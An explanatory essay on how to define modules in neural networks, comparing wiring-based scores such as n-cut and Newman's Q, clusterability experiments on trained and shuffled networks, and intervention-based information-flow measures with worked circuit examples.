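# What counts as a module in a neural network: connectivity, communication and function

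## What people mean by a module, and what a definition must capture

A module in a neural network is a part of the network that does most of its computation internally and exchanges little with the rest. A network is modular to the degree that it splits into such parts. This picture is common among people who study neural networks, but they have not agreed on how to make it exact. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023), a survey of the field, lists five properties of modules: they can be replaced, combined with others, and reused elsewhere; they depend only to a limited extent on their neighbours; and they have a specialised function. Authors usually call a system modular on the basis of one or two of these properties, so two researchers can both report modularity in a network and mean different things.

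### Neurons, activations and information

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule, the ReLU, keeps the sum if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. If a neuron using this rule has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.3, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.3. With the same inputs and weights but a bias of −0.3, the sum is negative and the activation is zero.

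Neurons are usually arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. Training adjusts the weights and biases, together called the network's parameters, until the outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. The training distribution is the mix of inputs in those examples, including how often each appears. It matters for modularity because activation statistics, such as how often a neuron fires (takes a value above zero), depend on the inputs. A neuron may fire at a quite different rate on random noise than on photographs.

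A partition assigns every unit of a network to exactly one candidate module, and the assignment need not be sensible. There are 2⁹⁹ − 1 (roughly 6 × 10²⁹) ways to split 100 neurons into two groups, and nearly all of them are useless.

Researchers intervene on a part of a network to find out what it does. An intervention, written do(B = b), sets the activation of a part B to a chosen value b, whereas an observation only records the value that B takes by itself. An ablation is an intervention that removes a part's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero. Suppose neurons B and C both fire whenever a certain pixel is bright, and neither feeds into the other. Someone who sees B fire can infer that C is firing too, but forcing B to fire has no effect on C.

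Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another, a bit being the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Consider one signal from one neuron to another, and suppose the receiving neuron reacts only to whether the signal is above zero. If that happens on 5 inputs out of 10, the signal conveys 1.0 bit. If it happens on 9 out of 10, a guess of "above zero" would usually have been right anyway, and the signal conveys only −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. In both cases the computer stores the signal as a number with many digits, but digits that make no difference downstream convey nothing. For two variables B and C the general formula is

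I(B;C) = Σ P(b,c) log₂ [ P(b,c) / (P(b) P(c)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values b and c, and P(b,c) is the frequency with which the pair occurs. If B fires half the time and C always copies it, the pairs on–on and off–off each occur with frequency 0.5, where independence would give 0.25. Each pair contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, which makes one bit in all. If C is independent of B, every ratio in the formula is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. The formula is symmetric in B and C. By itself it measures what the two have in common, and leaves open whether either sends anything to the other.

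### Where the idea comes from

In ordinary speech, a module is a part that one can remove, repair and put back, like the battery of a torch. The economist Herbert Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, compared rates of interaction instead. He called multicelled organisms nearly decomposable because interaction within their components is much faster than interaction between them. A module in this sense can interact with the rest of the system, as long as it does so slowly. Software engineering adds the narrow interface. The computer scientist David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, proposed that each module of a program should hide one design decision from all the others, so that a programmer can change how the program stores its text, for example, by rewriting only one module. Philosophy of mind adds a concern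 with the direction in which information flows. Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that perception and language rely on modules, whose most important mark is encapsulation, meaning that while such a system processes its inputs, it cannot draw on information from elsewhere in the mind. The classic illustration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is the kind of drawing in which two equal lines look unequal, even to a viewer who has just measured them. Fodor also described a limit on the information that gets out of a module. A neural network can have one limit without the other, as when a group of neurons takes inputs from everywhere but feeds only one other group.

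### A first-pass definition and its use

These ideas suggest a first-pass definition, in which a system is modular to the extent that one can describe it as a set of distinct modules with more communication inside them than between them. Communication here means the influence of one part's activations on another's while the network runs. Of the five properties that Sun and Guyon list, this definition includes only limited dependence, so a module need not be reusable or have a function that anyone can name.

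Much of the demand for an exact definition of a module comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers hope to understand each part alone and then combine the results, which could reduce the work. For example, tracing every pairwise influence among 100 neurons means examining 4,950 pairs. If the neurons form ten modules of ten, with nothing passing between modules, only 450 pairs remain.

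Parnas made the same case for software. His example program takes lines of text and lists every rotation of every line in alphabetical order, and he divided it into modules in two ways. The first division has a module for each processing step: reading, rotating, sorting and printing. A programmer trying to understand the printing module also has to understand something of the other three, because they build the tables it prints from. In the second division, each module hides a design decision from the others. Parnas admitted his judgment was subjective, but he thought a reader could study this version one module at a time.

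Some of the benefit remains when modules are not fully isolated from one another. Consider a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the building starts out unevenly heated, then after a few hours the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms. One thermometer per room is then enough. An interpretability researcher would similarly like to replace the inside of a module with a short summary whenever the question concerns the whole network.

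A useful definition of a module must allow the answer that a network has none. Somebody who can only understand modular systems has a motive to find modules, and the tools make it easy. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) points out that the usual graph-partitioning algorithms divide a graph into however many groups the user asked for, even if the groups reflect no real structure.

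### What a definition must capture

A modularity score depends on both the network and how it is partitioned into modules. For example, six neurons might be linked in two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. If each triangle is a module, all six links lie inside modules. If neurons 3 and 4 swap modules, only two links lie inside modules and four cross between them, although the network is the same. Similarly, Parnas observed that the two versions of his program, which were divided into modules differently, could be identical once assembled into running code.

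A natural way to score the network itself is to use the score of its best partition. But the partition that puts every neuron in a single module must be excluded or at least penalized, because it has no communication between modules and so gets a perfect score. Amer and Maul describe the same problem with simply counting the links inside groups.

Modularity is widely taken to be relative to a partition, but requiring that modules not overlap is a choice. Sun and Guyon also allow soft divisions, in which one part belongs to several modules. They allow a single layer to count as a module too, although under the first-pass definition, dividing a plain feedforward network into layers is about as bad as a partition can get. Activations in such a network pass only from one layer to the next, and neurons in the same layer have no connections with one another, so all of the communication runs between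 modules. Dividing a network by layer is also the neural counterpart of dividing a program by processing steps, which Parnas argued against.

A network that consists of two isolated subnetworks, each densely connected inside, should get the best possible modularity score. Definitions based on wiring and definitions based on communication agree here, because no signal can pass between unconnected subnetworks. A definition based on function may also require the subnetworks to do different jobs, which two isolated but identical copies of a network would not. Selective damage would provide evidence of different jobs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of people who lose the ability to recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal.

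At the other extreme, every pair of neurons in a network exchanges the same amount, so no split is better than any other. Suppose 100 neurons exchange one unit per pair. In an even split, 2,450 units stay inside the modules and 2,500 cross between them. In a split of 90 against 10, 4,050 stay inside and only 900 cross. Raw totals therefore make the lopsided split look very modular, even though the network has no modular structure. "More communication inside" must instead mean more in proportion to the number of pairs, more than chance would produce, or something similar. The two standard scores for wiring, the normalised cut (n-cut) and Newman's Q, each include such a correction. Few people would dispute the extreme cases, but the choice of correction is open, and it affects every network in between.

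Modules can also contain modules. Organs consist of cells, and cells contain proteins with parts of their own. In Simon's account of near decomposability, interactions are faster within modules than between them at every level. Amer and Maul cite evidence of modular structure in the brain at scales from clusters of synapses to whole regions. A measure of modularity should therefore be applicable within each module it finds, but it should not have to find further modules there. Sun and Guyon hold that many modular systems are hierarchical but that they need not be. Parnas likewise warned against confusing the benefits of a good decomposition with those of a hierarchy, although he meant a hierarchy of dependencies between programs rather than nested modules.

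The most contested requirement is that a measure of modularity should follow the flow of information rather than the architecture when the two differ. One argument for it uses a neuron with a bias so low that its sum never rises above zero on any training input. The weights leading out of this neuron carry no information, however large they are, but a measure that adds up weights still counts them in full. Another argument is that a measure should apply to different architectures. Convolutional networks, which slide a small set of weights across an image, and transformers, the design behind most language models, arrange their weights so differently that a rule for counting weights in one may make no sense in the other. There is also an unconfirmed conjecture that the modules in a trained network correspond to abstractions it has learned, which would make modularity a matter of information.

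Amer and Maul instead define a modular network as one that decomposes into subnetworks "based on connectivity patterns". This definition has some advantages. Training acts directly on the weights, and anyone can read them without first choosing a set of inputs. A neuron that stays at zero on every training example might also fire on an unfamiliar input, and then its outgoing weights would matter. The two approaches differ on whether modularity is a property of a network alone or of a network on a given range of inputs. Communication only takes place when the network processes an input, so anyone who accepts the first-pass definition has already largely tied modularity to data.

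Attempts to define a module precisely fall into four families. In definitions based on wiring, a module is a group of neurons with strong weights among its members and weak weights to everything else. Definitions based on communication depend on how much one group's activations influence another's, which researchers can test by intervening on the first group and recording the response in the second. In functional definitions, a module is a part that performs its own subtask, so ablating it harms one ability and spares the others. In definitions based on parameters, two parts are separate when the parameter changes that one can make in either part without altering the network's behavior on the data do not depend on the other part's parameters.

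## Modules as densely connected groups of neurons

The oldest way to define modules precisely is to treat a network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and look for groups of nodes with strong edges within groups and weak edges between them. Network scientists call these groups communities. Newman and Girvan describe them as densely connected subgroups in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2003).

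This approach needs only the weights and assumes no particular task, so it can find groups of neurons that no one was looking for. As von Luxburg (2007) points out in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, the standard method is also simple to implement, and ordinary linear algebra software solves it efficiently. Researchers can test the result against chance by shuffling the network's weights and measuring again.

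### Turning a network into a graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, represent a network as a graph in which every neuron is a node, including the inputs and outputs. Each connection between neurons in adjacent layers becomes an undirected edge, whose weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight. The graph leaves out the biases. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, each of which is the grid of activations that one filter produces. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that map one to the other.

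For example, take a network with inputs a and b, hidden neurons h1 and h2, and outputs y1 and y2. It consists of two chains, a–h1–y1 and b–h2–y2, in which every weight is 1, plus a connection of weight 0.2 from h1 to y2. The obvious partition makes each chain a module.

The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a module is the sum of its neurons' degrees. In the first chain the degrees are 1, 2.2 and 1, so the volume is 4.2. In the second they are 1, 2 and 1.2, which also makes 4.2. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a partition into modules X₁ to X_k is

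n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave module Xᵢ, and the sum runs over all k modules. Here it is 0.2/4.2 + 0.2/4.2 = 0.095. (Some papers, including the follow-up *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), put a factor of ½ in front, so their values are half as large.)

Dividing n-cut by k makes it easier to interpret. Suppose we pick a module at random, then one of the edge ends attached to it, with heavier edges more likely. Filan and colleagues show that the probability that this edge leads out of the module is n-cut/k. So n-cut/k is roughly the share of a module's connection weight that leaves it. This share is about 5% in the two-chain network, and would be 100% if each module were a whole layer of a feedforward network.

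Dividing by volume also solves the problem of lopsided splits. In the network of 100 neurons that all exchange one unit with one another, a split of 90 against 10 has far less communication between the modules than an even split, but both have an n-cut of 1.01. However, putting every neuron in one module gives an n-cut of 0, the best possible score, so the user has to fix k in advance.

### Newman's Q

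The other standard score, Q, is the share of edge weight inside modules minus the share one would expect by chance:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m) δᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of neurons i and j. Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between them, dᵢ and dⱼ are their degrees, m is the total edge weight, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if the two are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The term dᵢdⱼ/2m is the average weight between i and j if one placed the edges at random while keeping every neuron's degree. In the two-chain network, 4 of the 4.2 units of weight lie inside modules, a share of 0.95. Random placement would put half of the weight inside modules, so Q is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

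The physicist Mark Newman explained the subtraction in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006). He argued that a good division has fewer edges between groups than expected, and that merely having few is not enough. His formula was for edges that are either present or absent, but an earlier paper, *Analysis of weighted networks*, had shown that one can treat a weighted edge as several parallel edges, which lets Q apply to connection weights.

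Q is 0 for an undivided network. If every division scores below 0, leaving the network whole maximises Q, and the network has no modules by this measure. Newman also tested his method for maximising Q on friendships in a karate club that had split in two after a dispute. Using only the friendships, the method found two groups that matched the real factions exactly.

A positive Q is weaker evidence than this success suggests. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* argues that searching for the partition with the highest Q systematically overfits, picking out groups that arose only by chance in a random graph. The search can also miss real groups. It found 18 communities in an artificial network that had 30.

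### Spectral clustering, step by step

Scoring a given partition is easy, but finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, and no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for large networks. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem by first assigning each neuron a few numbers on a continuous scale, then using these numbers to sort the neurons into groups.

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix A, with a row and a column for each neuron, and put the degrees on the diagonal of a second matrix D.
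2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A). If every neuron has a number, multiplying L by the list of numbers gives the difference between each neuron's number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, each neuron's number is close to its neighbours' average, so strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
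4. Use each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and group nearby neurons with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest group centre, recomputes the centres and repeats.

For the two-chain network with k = 2, the first eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0 and the same number for every neuron. The second has an eigenvalue of 0.083, with the numbers −0.99, −0.91 and −0.99 for a, h1 and y1, and 1.09, 1.00 and 0.74 for b, h2 and y2. The two chains are easy to tell apart, though y2's number is a little closer to those of the first chain because of its connection to h1.

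Researchers still use spectral clustering to find modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) applies it to trained weights, using Laplacian eigenvectors and k-means. Choosing the number of modules, k, is a separate problem, and the paper bases its choice on the largest gap between successive eigenvalues.

### Trained networks against their shuffled copies

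Filan and colleagues applied spectral clustering to image classifiers, with k = 12 in the main experiments. Their simplest networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. These had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and were trained to classify either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After ordinary training, the researchers pruned the networks by gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero as training continued. They did this because pressure to save connections may be a cause of modularity in living things.

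A low n-cut can be an accident of how the weights are distributed. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, some grouping will probably look good however the weights are arranged. So the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, clustered each shuffled copy, and compared its n-cut with the original's. These are the averages for MNIST, over five training runs each:

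| Training | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | no | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | no | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| No regularisation | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
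| L2 penalty | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Before training, the n-cuts of these networks lay between 10.2 and 10.4. Pruning usually lowered them, and dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, lowered them further relative to the shuffled copies. The group's earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), observes that one might have expected the opposite, because dropout encourages a neuron to spread its weight over many inputs in case some are set to zero.

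The L1 and L2 penalties, which push weights toward zero, gave erratic results. After L1 training and pruning, the shuffled copies had an n-cut of only 2.72, probably because so few sizeable weights were left that shuffling them produced nearly disconnected pieces, which can be separated by cutting very little weight. Similarly, a few of the networks trained with L2 had an n-cut close to zero because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they thought the low values did not reflect the bulk of the network. That seems sensible, but it means that some networks had almost perfect n-cut scores that the researchers themselves did not think they deserved.

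Two further experiments tested possible causes of the effect in pruned MLPs. The first used networks trained on images of random noise with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, the pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies (an n-cut of 9.34 against 9.33 without dropout). When there were only 3,000 images, the networks without dropout memorised them all. Their n-cut was 8.75 against 9.15, and all ten were more clusterable than every shuffled copy. Clusterability therefore seems to come from learning something, even random labels, and not from the training procedure alone. The second experiment shuffled only the nonzero weights, which keeps the pattern of connections. The real networks were still more clusterable than these copies, so the pattern of connections left by pruning does not fully explain the effect.

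Convolutional networks were less consistent. Small ones trained on MNIST without regularisation and then pruned had an n-cut of 10.46, worse than the 10.03 of their shuffled copies. A mid-sized VGG-style network, trained on small colour photographs with dropout and pruning, had an n-cut of 6.34, much better than the 7.98 of its shuffled copies.

The paper also covers six larger networks that other researchers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but the margins were sometimes tiny. ResNet-50 scored 4.13 and its copies 4.19. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its copies averaged 2.94. Shuffling keeps the architecture and scrambles what the network learned, so nearly all of Inception-V3's clusterability must come from its architecture. Filan and colleagues likewise attribute its low score to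 its modular architecture.

### Above chance and still far from separate

A comparison with shuffled copies shows whether a network's wiring is unusual, and the share of weight that leaves a module shows whether the modules are separate. Wiring can be unusual even when the modules are not very separate. With four clusters, ten MNIST networks trained with dropout and pruning had an average n-cut of 1.84, against 2.04 for their shuffled copies, and each of the ten had a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffled copies. Dividing 1.84 by the four clusters shows that about 46% of the weight attached to a typical cluster still leaves it, compared with 51% in the shuffled networks and around 60% in untrained ones.

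When the same kind of network is divided into twelve clusters, about 70% of the clusters' weight is on connections that leave the cluster. This share tends to rise with the number of clusters, because each cluster then contains less of the network, so 70% is not directly comparable with 46%. Neither figure fits a part that does most of its work internally and exchanges little with the rest. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". With two clusters, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network was significantly more clusterable than its copies.

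Filan and colleagues tried to make networks easier to divide by adding the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian to the training loss, since low eigenvalues mean that a graph is easy to divide. They used a smaller MLP, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and shrunken MNIST images. (The eigenvalue calculations were slow, largely because of a coding problem that they noticed too late.) The penalty lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93. Pruning as well lowered it to 5.51, but test accuracy was then 89.6%, compared with 93.4% for networks with pruning alone.

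According to the paper, the penalised networks were more clusterable both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled copies. Its table supports the relative claim only for the pruned networks, which scored 5.51 against 6.31 for their copies (lower scores mean more clusterable). The unpruned networks scored 8.93 against 8.14, so they were less clusterable than their copies. The penalty seems to have changed the distribution of weights so that almost any arrangement of them would be easier to divide into clusters.

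A simpler method worked better. Before training, the researchers randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, then trained as usual. After pruning, the MNIST networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their copies, with no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks.

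None of this shows that the clusters do different jobs. The 2020 paper began to test this by disabling the part of a cluster that lay in one layer and checking whether accuracy fell more than it did after disabling the same number of random neurons. It did for some parts, but many others were too small to count as important or made a difference of less than one percentage point. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of MNIST digits and pictures of vertical lines. If different regions specialised in different kinds of image, these networks should have been more clusterable than those trained on either kind alone, but their n-cut was 7.96, between the 7.36 for lines and the 8.88 for digits. This is weak evidence against specialisation, because the images of lines are highly artificial. The paper's other test, on images made of two halves, examines more directly whether wiring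 follows function.

### Weights that carry no signal

A more basic objection is that the graph counts the weights of neurons even if they never fire. For example, if both inputs of the two-chain network are always between 0 and 1, a bias of −5 on h1 keeps it at zero, so the first chain carries no signal from its input, but n-cut is still 0.095 and Q is still 0.45.

Using absolute values of the weights causes a related problem. Suppose two neurons in one module always have equal activations, and connect to a neuron in another module with weights 3 and −3. Their contributions cancel, so the second module receives nothing from them, but n-cut counts six units of weight between the modules. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the signs, using a version of Q that also accounts for the direction of each connection. It measures how much more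 positive weight lies inside modules than chance would produce, and subtracts the same measure for negative weight. This describes the wiring better, but it would not reveal that the two neurons' contributions cancel, because the weights do not show that their activations are always equal.

### The rescaling problem

Even if every neuron fires and no signals cancel, n-cut can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In the two-chain network with zero biases, we can multiply the weight coming into h1 by 0.1 and the weights going out of it by 10. Because h1 is a ReLU, its activation falls to a tenth of what it was, and the larger outgoing weights exactly make up for this, so the outputs are the same for every input. If a is 3, for instance, h1 used to have an activation of 3 and contribute 3 to y1 and 0.6 to y2. Its activation is now 0.3, and it still contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3 to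 y1 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to y2.

The graph, however, is very different. The edge from a to h1 now has weight 0.1, the edge from h1 to y1 has weight 10, and the cross connection has weight 2. The volumes of the two modules are 22.2 and 6, so n-cut is 2/22.2 + 2/6 = 0.42, more than four times the original value. Q drops from 0.45 to 0.19.

The modules can change too. In the original network, moving y2 into the first chain's module would have raised n-cut from 0.095 to 0.52. In the rescaled network, the same move lowers n-cut from 0.42 to 0.37, and spectral clustering with k = 2 puts y2 there. Two networks that compute exactly the same function therefore end up with different modules, because one can infer little about influence from a weight without also knowing how large the activations it multiplies are.

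Filan and colleagues point out in an appendix of *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that a training penalty on clusterability would encourage such rescalings, which do not make a network more modular "in any real sense". They therefore normalise the weights after each training step. For every hidden neuron, they rescale the incoming weights and the bias so that their squares sum to 2, and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. This normalisation turns both versions of the two-chain network into the same network, with an n-cut of 0.065.

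This reply works against rescaling, but it has limits. The researchers normalised only when they used the penalty, so most of their published n-cuts come from unnormalised weights. I would not expect ordinary training to often produce a tenfold imbalance like the one above, but nobody can tell the size of the distortion from the n-cuts alone. The target of √2 is also a convention, which they chose because it suits the way such networks usually start training. A target of 1 would give the two-chain network an n-cut of 0.095. Normalisation also does nothing about a neuron that never fires.

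The paper calls clusterability "a graph-theoretic analog to modularity" and does not claim to define modularity itself. It also states that the measure uses neither the data nor the activations.

### A map of a whole transformer

The graph view has improved since 2021. The components of a transformer have no direct connections of the kind that Filan and colleagues counted. They write to and read from a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well one component's writing matches another's reading with the coupling coefficient

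C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix by which the first component writes, R is the matrix by which the second reads, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. For two single neurons, it measures how closely the direction in which one writes lines up with the direction in which the other reads. Making W ten times larger multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so the rescaling problem disappears. The chance level is exact as well. If the directions were random, C² would average 1/d, where d is the length of the residual stream (768 in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI).

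The method scores all 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Wang then grouped the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, into communities. One community contained all five of the model's induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying whatever followed it the first time. Ablating that community reduced the model's ability to copy in this way by 94.7%. Wang had not chosen any behaviour in advance, so this is probably the best evidence so far that researchers can find a group of components with a recognisable function from wiring alone.

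It is weaker evidence that the group exchanges little with the rest of the model. Because C ignores the overall size of the weights, a neuron that writes very weakly can have the same coupling as one that writes strongly. Wang also states that the map shows which channels the weights permit, not how much they are used on any particular set of inputs. A neuron that never fires therefore still has all of its channels on the map.

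## Modules as parts that send each other little information

Definitions based on communication are meant to measure how much information actually passes along the channels that the weights permit. A 2022 proposal measures it in bits, using interventions because three simpler measures fail.

### Three measures that fail

The simplest measure counts the numbers that pass between neurons. Every connection passes one number per input, so the count doesn't change with training and is the same for all neurons with equally many incoming connections. It also doesn't depend on whether the receiving neuron uses those numbers.

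The next candidate is mutual information between activations. It works when C gets all of its input from B, but it fails when B and C have an input in common. For example, a network trained to count both the ducks and the shadows in a photograph, where ducks cast many of the shadows, might use two unconnected tracks. If half of the photographs contain a duck, half contain a shadow, and 90% contain both or neither, the tracks' yes-or-no answers share 0.53 bits of information, all of it from the photographs. This problem arises nearly everywhere in feedforward networks, because almost any two neurons have some input in common. Training that minimises mutual information between groups of neurons, as in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), has the same problem, since it penalises groups for having similar inputs as well as for exchanging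 signals.

An obvious repair, subtracting whatever the input already determines, fails for ordinary networks. It leaves the conditional mutual information I(B;C|A), the number of bits that B and C still share once the input A is known. This is 0 for the ducks and shadows, as it should be, but it is also 0 for every pair of neurons in every ordinary network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a network has no randomness of its own, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine all the activations. Knowing A therefore leaves no uncertainty about B or C.

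Zero is clearly the wrong answer in some of these cases. Suppose A is the number 8,051, B finds its prime factors, 83 and 97, and C adds them to get 180. A determines C's result, but C depends on B for the factoring. Similarly, a person who hears the factors of a long number from a colleague learns something, even though the number already determined them. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) distinguishes between the information that a part of a system inherits from its causes and the information that it generates itself. In a deterministic network all of the information is inherited, so B's own contribution is zero under this distinction too.

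### Setting B to values it would not have taken

The 2022 proposal makes B's output uncertain by force.

1. Run the network on the whole training set and record how often B and C take each of their values. Call these frequencies P(b) and P(c).
2. Run the training set again, but on each input set B to a value drawn from P(b) without regard to the input. In the factoring example, B now often reports the factors of the wrong number.
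3. Record how often C takes each value when B is set to b. Call this P(c|do(B=b)).
4. Compute

I(B→C) = Σ P(b) P(c|do(B=b)) log₂ [ P(c|do(B=b)) / P(c) ]

where the sum runs over all values b and c. Ordinary mutual information has the same form, with the observed frequency P(c|b) in place of P(c|do(B=b)).

The result is 0 for the network that counts ducks and shadows, because falsifying the duck track doesn't affect the shadow track. It is positive in the factoring example, because C's sum changes with the factors B outputs.

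Counting bits also avoids two of the objections to counting weights. Rescaling h1's weights in the two-chain network doesn't change h1's effect on y1 and y2, so the number of bits stays the same. If h1 never fires, step 2 always sets it to zero, so it sends no bits however large its outgoing weights are.

The proposers offered the formula without proof. They reached it by intuition and checked it on a thought experiment with coin tosses. They were least sure about step 2, because one could also draw B's values from another distribution.

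To turn this formula into a modularity score, they suggested measuring the exchange between the two groups in every possible two-way split of the network. The split with the lowest exchange gives the modules, and the score is the average exchange over all splits divided by this minimum. Suppose that of four neurons, 1 and 2 exchange one bit, 3 and 4 exchange one bit, every other pair exchanges 0.1 bits, and these amounts add up. There are three even splits. The exchange is 0.4 bits between {1,2} and {3,4}, and 2.2 bits in each of the other two. The average is 1.6 bits, so the score is 4. If every pair exchanged the same amount, the score would be 1. Uneven splits need extra weighting, as they do when counting connections, but the researchers left the choice of weighting open.

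### Three circuits

Small circuits are a good test because one can work out every frequency by hand. In each of these circuits, A is a fair input bit and B copies A.

In the shared-input circuit, B and C both copy A and have no link between them. Their observed mutual information is 1 bit. Setting B has no effect on C, so the interventional measure is correctly 0.

In the chain circuit, C copies B. Both measures give 1 bit, which is right again.

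In the XOR circuit, C receives A and B and computes A XOR B, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. In normal runs they never differ, so C is always 0 and the observed mutual information is 0. When an intervention sets B independently of A, C is 1 half of the time. The formula then divides ½ by the probability that C is 1 in normal runs, P(c=1), which is 0, so the result is infinite.

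The formula adds two terms. The first is how much C's behaviour depends on which value B is set to, and the second is how much the whole set of interventions changes C's overall frequencies. Only the first measures communication. In the XOR circuit the first term is 0, because C is 1 half of the time whether B is set to 0 or to 1, and the infinity comes entirely from the second. Replacing P(c) with C's frequencies in the intervened runs removes the second term, so the result for this circuit becomes 0 bits.

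C stays at 0 in normal running only because B cancels A. Anyone who studied A and C without B would get C's behaviour wrong, and a module should not depend on its surroundings in this way. An answer of 0 bits misses this dependence, though one could defend it because C never changes in normal running. A better method is to do the calculation separately for each value of A, still drawing B independently, and average the results. For a given A, C is then 1 for one value of B and 0 for the other, so B sends 1 bit. This method also gives the right answers for the shared-input circuit (0 bits) and the chain circuit (1 bit).

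### Information flow

Much of this was already in the literature on causality. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006; published in a journal in 2008) proposed a measure of information flow based on interventions. They compared it to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. The dye can be traced because none of it was in the river before, and likewise one can inject noise into one part of a system and look for it elsewhere. They warned that amounts of information, unlike amounts of water, are not additive.

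Their flow from B to C is the 2022 formula with the first correction already made:

flow(B→C) = Σ P(b) P(c|do(b)) log₂ [ P(c|do(b)) / Σ P(b′) P(c|do(b′)) ]

The sum in the denominator runs over all values b′ of B. It is never zero when the numerator is positive, because b is one of the values b′. This formula fixes the shared-input failure and avoids the infinity, but gives 0 for the XOR circuit.

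Ay and Polani also allow one to measure the flow while an intervention holds a third variable fixed. Fixing A does not help here, because B copies A and so has only one possible value once A is fixed. The measured flow from B is then 0 even in the chain circuit, so this method fails in the same way as subtraction.

The result is different if A's signal reaches C through another neuron, R, in the same layer as B. Fixing R instead of A leaves B a fair bit, because R does not affect B, so the flow is 1 bit for both the chain and the XOR. In a similar example from Ay and Polani, two nodes copy the same bit and a third copies one of them. The conditional mutual information is 0, but the flow is 1 bit. In a strictly layered network, all of C's inputs come from one layer, so the others can always be fixed without freezing B. This is not always possible in a transformer, because a component can receive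 both an earlier component's output and the signal from which that output was computed.

### Causal strength

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, intervene on connections instead of neurons. They treat the connection from B to C as a wire, cut it, and feed the loose end with values drawn from P(b) independently of everything else. The strength of the connection is the relative entropy between the normal and the cut system, which measures in bits how badly the frequencies in the cut system predict what the normal system does. If A stands for all of C's other inputs, this comes to

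strength(B→C) = Σ P(a,b,c) log₂ [ P(c|a,b) / Σ P(b′) P(c|a,b′) ]

In the XOR circuit, C is always 0 in the normal system. With the wire cut, C is 0 half the time, so the strength is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For discrete activations, the formula cannot give an infinite strength, because the values fed into the cut wire include the normal one.

One can estimate it from ordinary data by recording B on every training example, shuffling the recorded values among the examples, and recomputing C with the shuffled values while leaving its other inputs unchanged. This is nearly the same experiment as in the 2022 proposal, except for what one compares afterwards.

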